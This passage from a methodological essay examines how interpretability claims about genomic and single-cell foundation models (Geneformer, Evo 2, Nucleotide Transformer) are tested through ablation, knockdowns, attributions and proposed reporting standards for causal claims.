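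A tool's failure to recover planted structure is therefore usually more informative than its success. If the test is solvable, as TopK showed for the simulated features, a tool that misses simple effects in clean data can't be trusted to find them in a genome. Success shows only that the tool works when the data have the planted form.

A closer test for genomic models would plant an invented motif in real DNA, with its natural base composition and repeats, and train a model on the result. Researchers could add a second invented pattern that has no function but often occurs near the motif. A good tool would have to find the motif and not label a feature as detecting it when that feature responds only to the second pattern.

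## Does a feature that the model uses match the biology?

An ablation test compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so it can't show whether a feature matches the biology. Checking that requires measurements from outside the model. The most useful case so far is Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer and scGPT, because he ablated features from one layer of Geneformer and then compared features from the same layer with gene knockdowns in living cells.

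### Specific effects inside the model

Each input position in these models is a gene, so a feature is active at some genes and inactive at others. Kendiukhov trained top-k SAEs on every layer of both models. He took the 20 genes at which each feature was most active on average and checked whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with gene sets from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulatory relationships. For example, one feature was most active at CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that work during cell division, so it got the label "cell cycle". Depending on the model and layer, 29% to 59% of features received at least one label.

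He then picked 50 richly annotated features from Geneformer's layer 11, set them to zero one at a time in 200 cells, and let the remaining layers run. For each feature he calculated a specificity ratio:

$$R = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{target}|}{|\bar{\Delta}_{other}|}$$

The ratio divides the average change in the model's output scores at genes that carry the feature's label by the average change at all other genes. If ablation affects both groups equally, the ratio is 1.

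The median ratio in Geneformer was 2.36, with 30 of the 50 features above 2 and six above 10. In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature reached 2, but Kendiukhov warns that the scGPT figure is probably too low. scGPT takes each gene's activity level as input, but he hadn't saved the original levels and had to enter 1 for every gene. No real cell has the same activity level for every gene, and features that depend on which genes are unusually active could hardly work normally with this input. The median of 0.98 is therefore very weak evidence that scGPT doesn't use its features.

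The Geneformer result supports the claim that the model uses the features, but the ratio overstates how specific their effects are. The labels come from the genes where a feature is most active, and setting a feature to zero has no direct effect at genes where it is already inactive. Some of the specificity therefore comes from how the target genes were chosen.

The ratio can also be large because the denominator is tiny. The top feature, labelled as inhibiting cell differentiation, had a ratio of 114.5, but ablating it changed the scores of its own genes by only −0.208, compared with +0.002 for the others. Ablating another feature, labelled for the spindle that separates chromosomes, changed the scores of its own genes by thirteen times as much (−2.799), but its ratio was only 7.6 because the other genes changed by −0.367. Since the formula averages the changes before dropping the sign,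 increases and decreases at the other genes can also cancel out and shrink the denominator.

A fair baseline would be the ratio for random features that are active in the same cells, or for random sets of genes. Kendiukhov ablated only annotated features in this study and reports neither comparison. The baseline could be above 1. Suppose ablation raised and lowered scores at random, and a feature had 20 target genes and 2,000 others. An average over 20 genes fluctuates about $\sqrt{2000/20} = 10$ times as much as one over 2,000, so ratios around 10 would be common without any biological specificity. Geneformer's median was much lower, so its changes are evidently not that random, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the 2.36 is due to biology.

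### The same layer under real knockdowns

For the comparison with cells, Kendiukhov used a public dataset of CRISPRi experiments on K562 cells. In CRISPRi, researchers guide a disabled version of the CRISPR protein to the start of a gene, where it blocks the gene's activity without cutting the DNA. They then measure which genes are active in the treated cells.

He chose 100 knocked-down genes, 48 of which were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and the genes they regulate. For each knockdown, he ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and looked for layer-11 features whose activation differed from that in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, he also tested whether the top genes of the responding features included more of its known targets than expected by chance.

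Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, and the average knockdown changed 2.54 out of about 4,600. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced a response that matched their known targets. If each factor had a 5% chance of matching by accident, 2.4 would match on average. The study's criterion for success was 30%, well above the range compatible with 3 out of 48 (about 1% to 17%).

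This doesn't contradict the ablation result. If cell-division genes tend to be active together, a feature for them helps Geneformer predict one such gene from the others, and ablating it makes those predictions worse. The model can rely on the feature without containing any information about which gene controls which. The feature corresponds to a real group of genes that work together, but a paper would be wrong to call it the regulatory programme of a factor.

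Passing the knockdown test would also have been limited evidence of regulatory knowledge, because the profiles came from cells in which the knockdown had already taken effect. If a factor's targets became less active, the input included that change, and any feature that tracks those genes could respond to it. A stricter test would remove only the factor from an untreated cell's profile and compare the predicted changes in other genes with those measured after the real knockdown.

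### Why did so few factors pass?

One possible reason is that, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships, and some of those it does contain may not hold in K562 cells. Suppose it lists ten targets of a factor among the 2,000 genes in a profile. Twenty random genes would include at least one of those targets about 10% of the time, so a single match isn't significant. A feature whose top 20 genes were all true targets would therefore fail if TRRUST listed only one of them.

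The most important control missing from the study is to run the same enrichment test without the model, on the genes whose measured activity changed after each knockdown. If those genes also matched TRRUST for only a few of the 48 factors, the problem would be in the database or the data, and no model could have passed the test.

The samples were also small, at 20 cells per knockdown. Single-cell measurements miss many of a cell's RNA molecules, and Geneformer receives only the ranking of genes by activity, so a modest drop in one target may hardly change the input. The test may therefore have been able to detect only broad changes in the cell's state. However, its baseline was 100,000 gene positions from untreated cells, and if it treated positions in the same cell as independent observations, it would have found too many responses. Comparing 20 untreated cells with the other untreated cells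 would show how many of the 92 detections could be false.

A third possibility is that Geneformer encodes the relationships but the SAE missed them, perhaps because it was trained only on K562 cells. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on an equal mix of K562 data and data from immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of factors that passed at layer 11 rose from three to five. Zero, four and one passed at the other three layers he tested. None of the original three factors (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) was among the new five at layer 11, as one would expect if most of the passes were accidental.

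He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself, not in the SAE or its training data, but this experiment varied only the training data. Both SAEs had the same design and size, and the simulations with known dictionaries showed that an SAE can miss many true features. A probe trained on Geneformer's raw activations to recognize a factor's targets would test the model without relying on an SAE.

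*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a companion study by the same researcher, provides better evidence against the model. It used attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, to derive a score for each pair of genes. Simple properties of individual genes predicted regulatory relationships better than these scores did, and adding the scores didn't improve the predictions. This result can't be due to a bad SAE, because the study didn't use one. The scores did contain a lot of information about where the data came from. A classifier could use them to identify the donor with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 and the laboratory method with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

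The training task rewards a model for learning which genes are active together, whatever the reason. This makes a limitation of the model the most likely explanation for Geneformer, although the knockdown test alone can't establish it. There is less evidence about scGPT, because Kendiukhov didn't run the knockdown test on it.

### A working element in the wrong place

The sensitivity to AT content that Cheng and Zhang found in DNA sequence models raises the same problem. The other part of their benchmark, the Mechanistic Invariance Test, covers misplaced regulatory elements, which the models failed to detect.

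Cheng and Zhang tested five genomic language models on *E. coli* promoters because the layout of these promoters is well understood. The promoters contain two short motifs, TTGACA and TATAAT, normally about 17 bases apart. Changing the second motif to TGTAAT weakens the promoter. An AT-rich "UP element" before the first motif or the letters TGT directly before the second can compensate. Cheng and Zhang built weakened promoters, repaired versions with both additions, and versions with the UP element moved behind the first motif, where it has no benefit. They then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the sequences.

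| Model | Repaired ranked above weakened | Correct placement ranked above wrong placement |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 54% | 40% |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% |
| Biophysical model, fixed positions | 100% | 98% |
| Biophysical model, relative positions | 100% | 92% |
| Biophysical model, no position rules | 63% | 56% |

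HyenaDNA's 63% in the first column is the only language-model result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. AT content can explain this result, even if HyenaDNA hasn't learned how promoters compensate for a weak motif. The repaired promoters are richer in A and T, which raises the probability that HyenaDNA gives to any sequence. Replacing the UP element with random DNA of the same AT content gave almost the same result (62%). The model's output does depend on AT content, but in the bacterium AT-rich DNA helps only in the right place.

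The biophysical model has about 100 parameters. It adds up position weight matrix scores for the two motifs, gives fixed bonuses for the UP element and the TGT, and subtracts a penalty if the spacing is wrong. The first version looks for each element exactly where Cheng and Zhang had put it, so it succeeds by construction. They so wrote a second version that searches the whole sequence and checks only the order and spacing of the elements, which still scored 92%. Without any position rules, the score fell almost to the level of the language models.

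The test is therefore solvable, and position is the information needed to solve it. But the researchers wrote the rules themselves, using the same textbook knowledge that the test covers, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model would *learn* these rules more easily than a large one.

Like Caduceus, the versions of HyenaDNA and the Nucleotide Transformer in this test were trained on human DNA, so they had little opportunity to learn the rules of bacterial promoters. Cheng and Zhang call GROVER a bacterial model and argue from its failure that unfamiliar DNA isn't the problem, but judging by its title, the paper they cite for GROVER is about the human genome. That leaves Evo 2 as the only one of the five models whose training data included bacterial DNA. It ranked the correct placement higher in 23 of 50 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate between 32% and 61%. This is good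 evidence that the probabilities from the small version of Evo 2 don't reflect the placement rule, but weak evidence about genomic language models in general.

Cheng and Zhang also claim that Evo 2 and Caduceus assign higher probability to sequences with the element in the wrong position, because moving it there raised the average log-probability by 0.55 and 0.75, respectively, with 30 sequences per position. In HyenaDNA, the only model for which they give the spread, the standard deviation was around 4, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1. If the spread is similar in the other two models, both differences could easily be due to chance.

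The probability a model assigns to a sequence is also only an indirect measure of what the model has learned about the sequence's function. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* explains that this probability reflects evolutionary plausibility, which depends partly on how closely the sequence resembles natural genomes. An unusual artificial promoter could work well and still get a low probability. Evo 2 might also encode the placement rule without the rule having much effect on the total probability of 100 bases. Researchers could check this by training a probe on the model's activations to tell correct placements from wrong ones.

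There is some evidence that the weakness extends beyond bacterial promoters. In the preprint *Canonical self-supervised pretraining paradigm constrains the capacity of genomic language models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues evaluated 11 genomic language models on several gene regulation tasks and found that they offered only limited advantages over a random baseline.

### When the model and the data disagree

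Attributions can be accurate for a model whose predictions are useless. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) showed this in *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction*, using networks that predict how well a small interfering RNA (siRNA) of 19 bases will silence its target. siRNAs are short RNA molecules that silence a gene by causing the cell to destroy its messenger RNA. Researchers might use such a network's attributions to decide which bases to change, so Khodagholi and Yousefi tested whether those bases matter to the network.

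For each siRNA, Khodagholi and Yousefi took the set $T$ of the three positions with the largest gradients, tried all three alternative bases at each, and averaged the absolute change in the predicted efficacy $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta(T) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{1}{3} \sum_{b \neq x_i} \big|\hat{y}(x) - \hat{y}(x_{i \leftarrow b})\big|$$

Here $x_{i \leftarrow b}$ is the sequence with base $b$ at position $i$. They compared the effect at the chosen positions with the average effect at random positions containing the same bases. The gradients passed if the chosen positions had a larger effect in more than half of the siRNAs and the difference was statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations.

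They trained and tested networks on four datasets. When training and test data came from the same dataset, the gradients passed in 19 of 20 cases. Controls with random weights, shuffled training labels or shuffled gradients all failed. The table shows some of the results when the test data came from a different dataset. The third column is again an AUC, here for separating highly effective siRNAs from the rest. The last column is the share of siRNAs for which the chosen positions mattered more than random ones.

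| Trained on | Tested on | Prediction (AUC) | Chosen positions matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | Mix | 0.773 | 98.5% |
| Mix | Taka | 0.497 | 97.5% |
| Hu | Taka | 0.535 | 100% |
| Taka | Hu | 0.490 | 9.5% |

A network trained on Mix predicted no better than chance on Taka, yet its gradients passed the test easily. Khodagholi and Yousefi call this "faithful-but-wrong". It can happen because the test's formula contains only the network's predictions and no measured efficacy. An ablation test has the same limitation. The last row shows a different failure, in which the gradients didn't identify the positions that mattered to the network.

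It is less clear which dataset, if any, is wrong. Hu covers 34 human genes and measures the remaining messenger RNA, whereas Taka targets a single gene for a light-producing protein and measures the protein. Networks trained on Taka predict held-out Taka siRNAs well (0.84) and depend mostly on positions 9 to 11, while the other networks depend on positions 1 to 4. Khodagholi and Yousefi suggest that the middle positions may matter in Taka because of the shape of that one messenger RNA. If so, a network trained on Mix could be right about most siRNAs and wrong only about this target. The datasets differ in assay, target and cells, so separating these explanations would require testing the same siRNAs with both assays.

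A mismatch can also expose an error in the reference data. *Decode-gLM* found a viral enhancer feature that was active on the CMV enhancer, a regulatory element from human cytomegalovirus, and traced the feature to contaminated databases. It would have been easy to dismiss the viral label as wrong, because the CMV enhancer contains binding sites for several human transcription factors, and a feature for dense clusters of such sites might respond to it even if the model had never seen the virus.

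But because of the contamination, the model had seen the enhancer itself. Laboratories routinely put this enhancer into plasmids, the small rings of DNA they use to carry genes into cells, so stray plasmid DNA is one plausible source of the contamination. *Decode-gLM* also probed a randomly initialized model to confirm that the features were learned during training. The feature therefore accurately represented the training data, and the researchers were wrong about what the data contained. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the sequenced organisms have this enhancer in their genomes.

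The same preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, also reports a more abstract feature related to several HIV annotations. This feature needn't come from contamination, because a sizeable part of the human genome is the remains of ancient retroviruses, and HIV is a retrovirus. An unexpected feature is a good reason to search the training data for contamination, but only the search can show whether there is any.

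### What laboratory tests can settle

Khodagholi and Yousefi use a separate term, "causal faithfulness", for the claim that changing a base changes the real outcome, and they point out that only laboratory experiments can test it. Only 2.81% of the papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed include such experiments. Several kinds of experiment could test whether a feature represents CTCF binding.

The simplest test is to mutate the motif and measure whether CTCF still binds the DNA in a test tube. This confirms which bases CTCF recognizes, but it can't explain why CTCF occupies only some copies of the motif in a cell. A control mutation should change the same number of bases nearby, and researchers have to check that neither mutation creates a new motif.

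In a reporter assay, researchers put the normal or mutated DNA next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, usually on a plasmid, and insert it into cells. They can test thousands of sequences at once, but the DNA is no longer in its normal place in the chromosome. This is a particular problem for CTCF, because a short plasmid can't reproduce the chromosome loops that CTCF helps to form.

Researchers can edit the motif in its normal place in the genome, then use ChIP-seq to check whether CTCF still binds there and other assays to check whether loops or gene activity have changed. This is the most direct test, but it's slow, covers few sites and applies only to the type of cell that was edited. A second CTCF site nearby may also make up for the loss. Removing CTCF from the cell complements this test. If a site loses its function both when its motif is mutated and when CTCF is removed,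 another protein with a similar motif is unlikely to be the cause. But removing CTCF affects many genes indirectly, so researchers have to measure the effects soon afterwards.

All of these test the motif. Testing the feature requires choosing sites by its activation. Suppose researchers destroy CTCF motifs of equal strength and similar base composition, half of them at sites where the feature is active. Suppose the CTCF signal then falls from 80 to 10 where the feature is active and from 20 to 10 where it isn't. The motif would account for 70 units of binding in the first group and 10 in the second, so the feature would distinguish sites where the motif attracts CTCF from sites where it mostly doesn't.

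If the feature does this by responding to a partner protein's motif next to the CTCF site, destroying only that motif should lower the feature's activation in the model. It should also lower the CTCF signal in the cell if the motif helps CTCF bind. If the activation falls but the CTCF signal doesn't, the motif merely tends to accompany binding.

Laboratory experiments have confirmed some findings from models simpler than deep networks. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reviews studies that used iterative random forests, which look for combinations of inputs that many decision trees use together. In a study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, one version of the method suggested five genes and gene interactions, and later laboratory experiments confirmed four. In fruit flies, published experiments supported 16 of the 20 pairwise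 interactions that the method ranked highest.

The heart study is the stronger of the two because its experiments came after the predictions. The fruit fly study relied for support on existing literature, which covers some genes much more thoroughly than others. Still, the heart study's four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, and the researchers tested only what the method had suggested, so the result doesn't show what the method missed.

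DNA sequences designed by neural networks have also passed laboratory tests. *NTv3* (2025) describes how InstaDeep, the company behind the Nucleotide Transformer, used the model to generate enhancers with chosen levels of activity and a preference for particular promoters. In cells, the enhancers differed in both respects as intended. The model must therefore have learned something true about what makes an enhancer strong, but the experiment doesn't identify the features responsible, and some of the differences could come from properties as simple as base composition. To test one feature, the researchers could generate pairs of enhancers that match in composition and known motifs but differ in that feature's activation, then check whether their activity in cells differs as the model predicts.

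## What must a reusable standard for causal claims require?

A feature can pass composition matching, ablation and two negative controls for the wrong reason, for example because it tracks pairs of bases whose frequencies still differ after GC matching. A reusable standard must therefore specify which claim each test supports and which other explanations could produce the same result. Four proposals from 2026 cover parts of this, three from research on language models and related networks and one from genomics.

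### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association concerns what occurs together in observed data. Intervention concerns what happens on average when someone changes something. A counterfactual concerns one particular case and what would have happened in it if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. For a CTCF feature, the levels look like this:

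| Level | Typical method | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probe or overlap score | One can read the presence of CTCF motifs from the model's activations |
| Intervention | Ablation or steering | Removing the feature in this way changes the average prediction on sequences like those tested |
| Counterfactual | Rerunning one site with and without the feature | Without the feature, the model would have made a different prediction at this site |

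An encoding claim belongs to the first level and a use claim to the second. Even a successful intervention supports less than papers often conclude from it. In Joshi and colleagues' example, researchers edit a language model's activations and the model starts to refuse requests. This shows that the edit changes refusals on the tested prompts, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other edits might work as well, or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

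Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, because they require a model of which variables stay fixed. That seems too pessimistic when the edit is fully specified. The Nucleotide Transformer always gives the same output for the same input, so a researcher can run one CTCF site with and without the feature, and the difference is the counterfactual effect of that edit. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. "If the model had not recognised CTCF here" doesn't specify which activations would change, or to what values, and different choices give different answers. In biology, researchers can't directly test even a fully specified counterfactual, because nobody can rerun the same cell with a different motif.

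Joshi and colleagues also measured how often papers claim more than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had Claude Opus 4.5 assign a level to each method and to each claim's wording. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement. But the figure depends on judgement. It falls to 47.0% if claims that were counted as overstated only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. Seven language models given identical instructions produced rates between 34.4% and 65.6%.

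The verb "encodes" is part of the trouble. The audit's instructions put it on the counterfactual level, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The claim "the model encodes CTCF motifs" in a probing paper would therefore pass the checklist but exceed the paper's evidence by two levels in the audit. A standard has to define such verbs before anyone applies it.

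### How removing a component can mislead

An ablation can miss a component that the model uses. Suppose a model raises the log-odds of the correct hidden base by 2 when there is an intact CTCF motif nearby. Path A normally carries this signal, and path B is a backup that supplies whatever A fails to deliver. With $m = 1$ for an intact motif and $m = 0$ for a destroyed one,

$$a = 2m, \qquad b = \max(0,\; 2m - a), \qquad y = a + b$$

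| Test | $a$ | $b$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact motif, nothing removed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the motif | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the motif, copy A from the intact run | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing either path alone has no effect, although the output depends entirely on the two together. If the backup compensated for only 75% of the loss, removing A would lower the output by 0.5. A researcher who took that drop as A's normal contribution would underestimate it by a factor of four.

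The last row is an example of activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score for component $k$ as

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{patched}(x_{corr})\big) - F\big(M(x_{corr})\big)$$

where $x_{corr}$ is the corrupted input (here, the sequence with the destroyed motif) and $F$ is the measured output. For path A, the score is 2 − 0 = 2, so patching finds the path that ablation missed. In this example A is sufficient to produce the output but not necessary. Patching B gives zero because B is inactive in the intact run, so the backup only becomes visible when the researcher removes both paths.

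Testing every pair of features isn't practical, since an SAE with 8,192 features has about 33.5 million pairs. Researchers can instead remove together all the features that match the CTCF motif. If that has no effect, redundancy among those features can't be the reason, although the information may still take a route the SAE didn't capture.

Ablation can also produce an effect unrelated to how the model normally works. Suppose two features always have equal activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ on natural DNA, and a unit in a later layer computes $\max(0, z_2 - z_1)$, which is zero on every natural sequence. If both features are at 5 and the researcher sets the first to zero, the unit jumps to 5 and may change the output considerably. The researcher would conclude that the model uses the first feature, but the effect comes from a combination of activations that no natural sequence produces. Checking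 each feature separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because zero is a normal value for either one. Replacing the activation with one from another sequence doesn't help much, because the new value may still not match the other activations.

A useful check is to mutate the motif in the input until it is destroyed. Both features then fall together, the later unit stays at zero, and the output doesn't change. If ablating a supposed CTCF feature has a large effect but mutating the motif has almost none, the ablation itself probably caused the effect. A large mutation effect with a small ablation effect is harder to interpret, because the mutation also changes everything else the model computes from those bases. Ablating many features at once guards against redundancy but makes an unnatural state more likely.

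### Why validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers routinely report a good score where they should explain why the score supports their conclusion. They borrow the term "identification" from econometrics. An economist who finds that people with more schooling earn more can't conclude that schooling raises pay, however large the difference, without an argument that the people compared were otherwise alike.

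The same applies to an ablation. Suppose that removing a feature shifts the model's predictions at CTCF motifs by a KL divergence of 0.2, and that most of the tested motifs lie in one family of repeats. The feature might detect the motif, or it might detect the repeat family:

| Sequence | Shift if the feature detects the motif | Shift if it detects the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with intact motif | 0.2 | 0.2 |
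| Repeat with destroyed motif | 0 | 0.2 |
| Motif outside the repeat | 0.2 | 0 |

If all the test sequences are of the first kind, both explanations predict the same result. A million more would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise but wouldn't favour either explanation. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the two explanations belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. Testing the second and third kinds of sequence would distinguish the two explanations. A paper that tests only the first kind can still claim that the feature detects the motif, but it must state the assumption that the repeats play no role.

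Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on language-model interpretability to see whether they state such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim, three did so partly, and two distinguished validation from causal support. Those two papers were mainly about how validation can fail. One person did all the coding and the sample was hand-picked, so the audit illustrates the problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

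A second audit covered 30 papers and used two independent coders. Lin and Liu again found no section on assumptions in any paper. Nineteen papers (63%) substituted validation for identification under a strict rule, and 26 (87%) did under a permissive one. The coders disagreed on about seven papers, which accounts for the whole difference between the two counts.

Lin and Liu call the absence of assumption sections their robust finding, but the second audit adds almost no evidence for it. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the first ten papers. The criterion is also strict, since a paper could state every assumption clearly in its methods section and still count as lacking an assumption section.

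Neither the argument about identification nor the disclosure that Lin and Liu ask for depends on these counts. An abstract should state whether the claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one. Researchers should test each core assumption, calculate how the result would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it. They should also discuss what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails.

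For a CTCF feature, the list would include at least four assumptions: that the compared sequences don't differ in anything else the feature responds to, that no other component takes over after the ablation, that the edited activations remain close to natural ones, and that the SAE's features are sensible units to test. The last is the hardest to defend. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. They take this as evidence that SAEs don't recover a single true set of features. The larger SAE may have had room for more concepts, but that makes it harder to explain why the same work also found that its features break down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

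### Guidelines for genomics

Proposals for genomics predate this debate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) recommended three steps in *Best Practices for Interpretable Machine Learning in Computational Biology*: check that the model predicts well on new data, test the interpretability method on synthetic data with a known answer, and compare its results with well-studied biology. In one demonstration, they inserted motifs into random DNA and found that DeepLIFT scores could fail to distinguish the motifs from the background.

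The seven guidelines that Zhou and colleagues derive from their audit are more specific. They regard the first four as mandatory, because these require little extra work. The next two need more computation, and the last needs a laboratory.

1. Apply at least three interpretability methods of different types and report how well they agree.
2. Compare the scores with random scores, and with scores for shuffled sequences.
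3. Define quantitative criteria before looking at the explanations, instead of judging them by eye.
4. Report results for all test sequences, and explain how any examples were selected.
5. Test whether masking the high-scoring bases changes the prediction more than masking random ones, and whether those bases alone preserve it.
6. Repeat the evaluation under different conditions, such as GC-rich and AT-rich DNA, promoters and enhancers, or confident and uncertain predictions.
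7. In laboratory experiments, draw targets at random from the whole range of scores, register them in advance, include positive and negative controls, and report every result.

Two of the recommendations need changes. Shuffling individual bases preserves GC content but destroys repeats and changes how often a C precedes a G. A feature that responds to either would behave differently on shuffled DNA and so seem to have passed the control. A shuffle that preserves the frequencies of neighbouring pairs would help with the change in C-before-G frequency, but not with the loss of repeats.

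Zhou and colleagues also advise researchers to stop if different methods strongly disagree. In their own audit, no two methods agreed well, yet all five usually found most of the CTCF site. Following this rule strictly could have ended the study before it reached its clearest success. Disagreement alone doesn't justify stopping, but it is a good reason to find out what each method measures.

### Reviewing a claim after publication

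Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep checking claims after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other on how a neural network performs the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

The proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where researchers post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results that don't amount to a paper. This material is currently scattered over forums, social media and private messages. The second is a set of guidelines that the community writes from recurring lessons and that anyone can challenge with evidence. The third is a system that records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warns everyone following the claim if any of them fails.

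One of their precedents, the 2001 MIAME standard from genomics, specifies the minimum information that researchers should report about experiments using microarrays, an older tool for measuring gene activity. The example is encouraging but modest, because complete reporting lets others find errors but doesn't prevent them.

The platform has no users yet, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, and checking other people's work earns researchers little credit. They hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications will change this. Automation could reduce the effort of checking. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) presented MechEvalAgent, a system in development that checks whether automated interpretability studies follow their plans, whether their experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalize. Rerunning an experiment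 catches coding errors and missing files but not a composition confound, which recurs in every run.

The four proposals would catch different mistakes. The checklist by Joshi and colleagues is best at catching papers that describe an overlap score as evidence of use. Lin and Liu's disclosure would prompt researchers to consider backup paths, but only if they think to write down the relevant assumption. The guidelines by Zhou and colleagues would expose a paper that shows three good examples out of hundreds, and the comparison of GC-rich with AT-rich DNA might reveal a feature that tracks composition. But the guidelines concern attributions to input bases and don't cover ablations of internal features, retraining from different random starts, or correction for many tests. Continuous review could catch any of these errors, but only later and only in claims that somebody checks.

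### A record for the CTCF feature

The record below combines the four proposals with the controls that the genomic studies lacked. None of the sources proposes this exact combination, and the thresholds are suggestions. The record describes a planned test and contains no results.

| Requirement | Entry for a CTCF feature |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | In one layer of the Nucleotide Transformer, a feature separates CTCF sites occupied in K562 cells from unoccupied sites of equal affinity, and the model's predictions depend on it. No claim about other cell types or about why CTCF binds. |
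| Intervention | Subtract the feature's contribution at each site and measure the probability of the correct hidden DNA. Repeat with all CTCF-matching features removed together, and compare with destroying the motif in the input. |
| Comparison group | One unoccupied site for each occupied site, with the same affinity |
| Nuisance variables | GC content (within 0.02), frequency of C followed by G, repeat family, distance to the nearest gene start |
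| Controls | Labels swapped only between sites of similar composition; other features that are equally active at the same sites; an SAE with a frozen random encoder; an untrained copy of the model |
| Thresholds fixed beforehand | An AUC of at least 0.60 for separating occupied from unoccupied sites, and an ablation effect at least twice that of the equally active control features |
| Correction for many tests | Choose 15 candidates without using chromosome 9, then require $p < 0.05/15 \approx 0.0033$ for each on chromosome 9 |
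| Replication | Repeat the whole search with five SAE random starts, two dictionary sizes, and DNABERT-2 |
| Reported failures | Results for all 15 candidates, the number of layers and features searched, and the share of occupied sites where the feature is inactive |

Separating selection from testing allows a much less strict correction for multiple testing. If a researcher tested all 8,192 features of a dictionary at the usual 5% level, about 410 would pass by chance. Correcting for all of them would require a $p$-value below about 0.000006. With only 15 candidates left for the final test, a $p$-value below 0.0033 is enough, provided that the researcher hasn't already looked at the test chromosome.

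The number of available sites also limits the claim. In the CTCF dataset that Zhou and colleagues built, 3,878 of the 103,518 sequences (3.7%) lie on chromosome 9. The occupancy rates that Yin and colleagues measured imply about 24,500 pairs of occupied and unoccupied sites in the same broad affinity class across the genome. If chromosome 9 has 3.7% of these pairs, it has about 900, but only about 100 are high-affinity because CTCF leaves few of the strongest sites unoccupied. An AUC of 0.60 would be about seven standard errors above chance for all 900 pairs, but only about 2.4 for the high-affinity pairs, which is below the corrected threshold. Matching for repeats and composition would leave even fewer pairs, so a claim about strong sites would need more test chromosomes.

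A replication should repeat the entire search rather than look for a copy of the original feature, because a retrained SAE may split the same information differently. The replication succeeds if the procedure again finds features that pass.

Researchers should also record in advance which weaker claim remains if a test fails. If the feature separates motifs from matched background but not occupied from unoccupied sites, it is a motif feature. If removing it has no effect, either alone or together with the other CTCF features, only the encoding claim remains. If it passes in one SAE out of five, it is a lead to follow up, and the abstract should describe it that way.

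### Exploratory work and empty compliance

One objection is that such a standard would burden exploratory research. Most discoveries in this field began with someone browsing features, and nobody could have registered the prophage feature in Evo 2 before finding it. Joshi and colleagues reply that their checklist isn't meant to discourage such work, and that a narrow claim with a clear scope contributes more than a broad one worded more strongly than its evidence supports. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claim.

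This exemption is sensible, but it gives researchers a reason to replace "causes" with a vaguer word such as "captures" and let readers infer causation. It would be better to base the requirements on what a paper claims than on the words it uses. An exploratory paper could fill in the first line of the record as "encoding claim, one layer, one SAE", report how many features the researchers looked at, and leave the rest blank. The next group could see from the blank lines what to test. For a paper that claims the model uses a feature, completing the full record takes moderate effort, since most entries need only existing data and additional runs of the same model. Retraining SAEs takes more computation, but a single graphics processor can do it.

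The second objection is harder to answer. Researchers can complete a checklist without understanding it, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing one can create a false sense of rigour. For example, a paper could truthfully report that a scrambled-label control showed no signal, although that control can't detect a GC confound. Reviewers also can't be expected to agree on every entry. In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, seven language models rated the wording of 186 claims using the same instructions and worked examples, and all seven assigned the same level to only 64.

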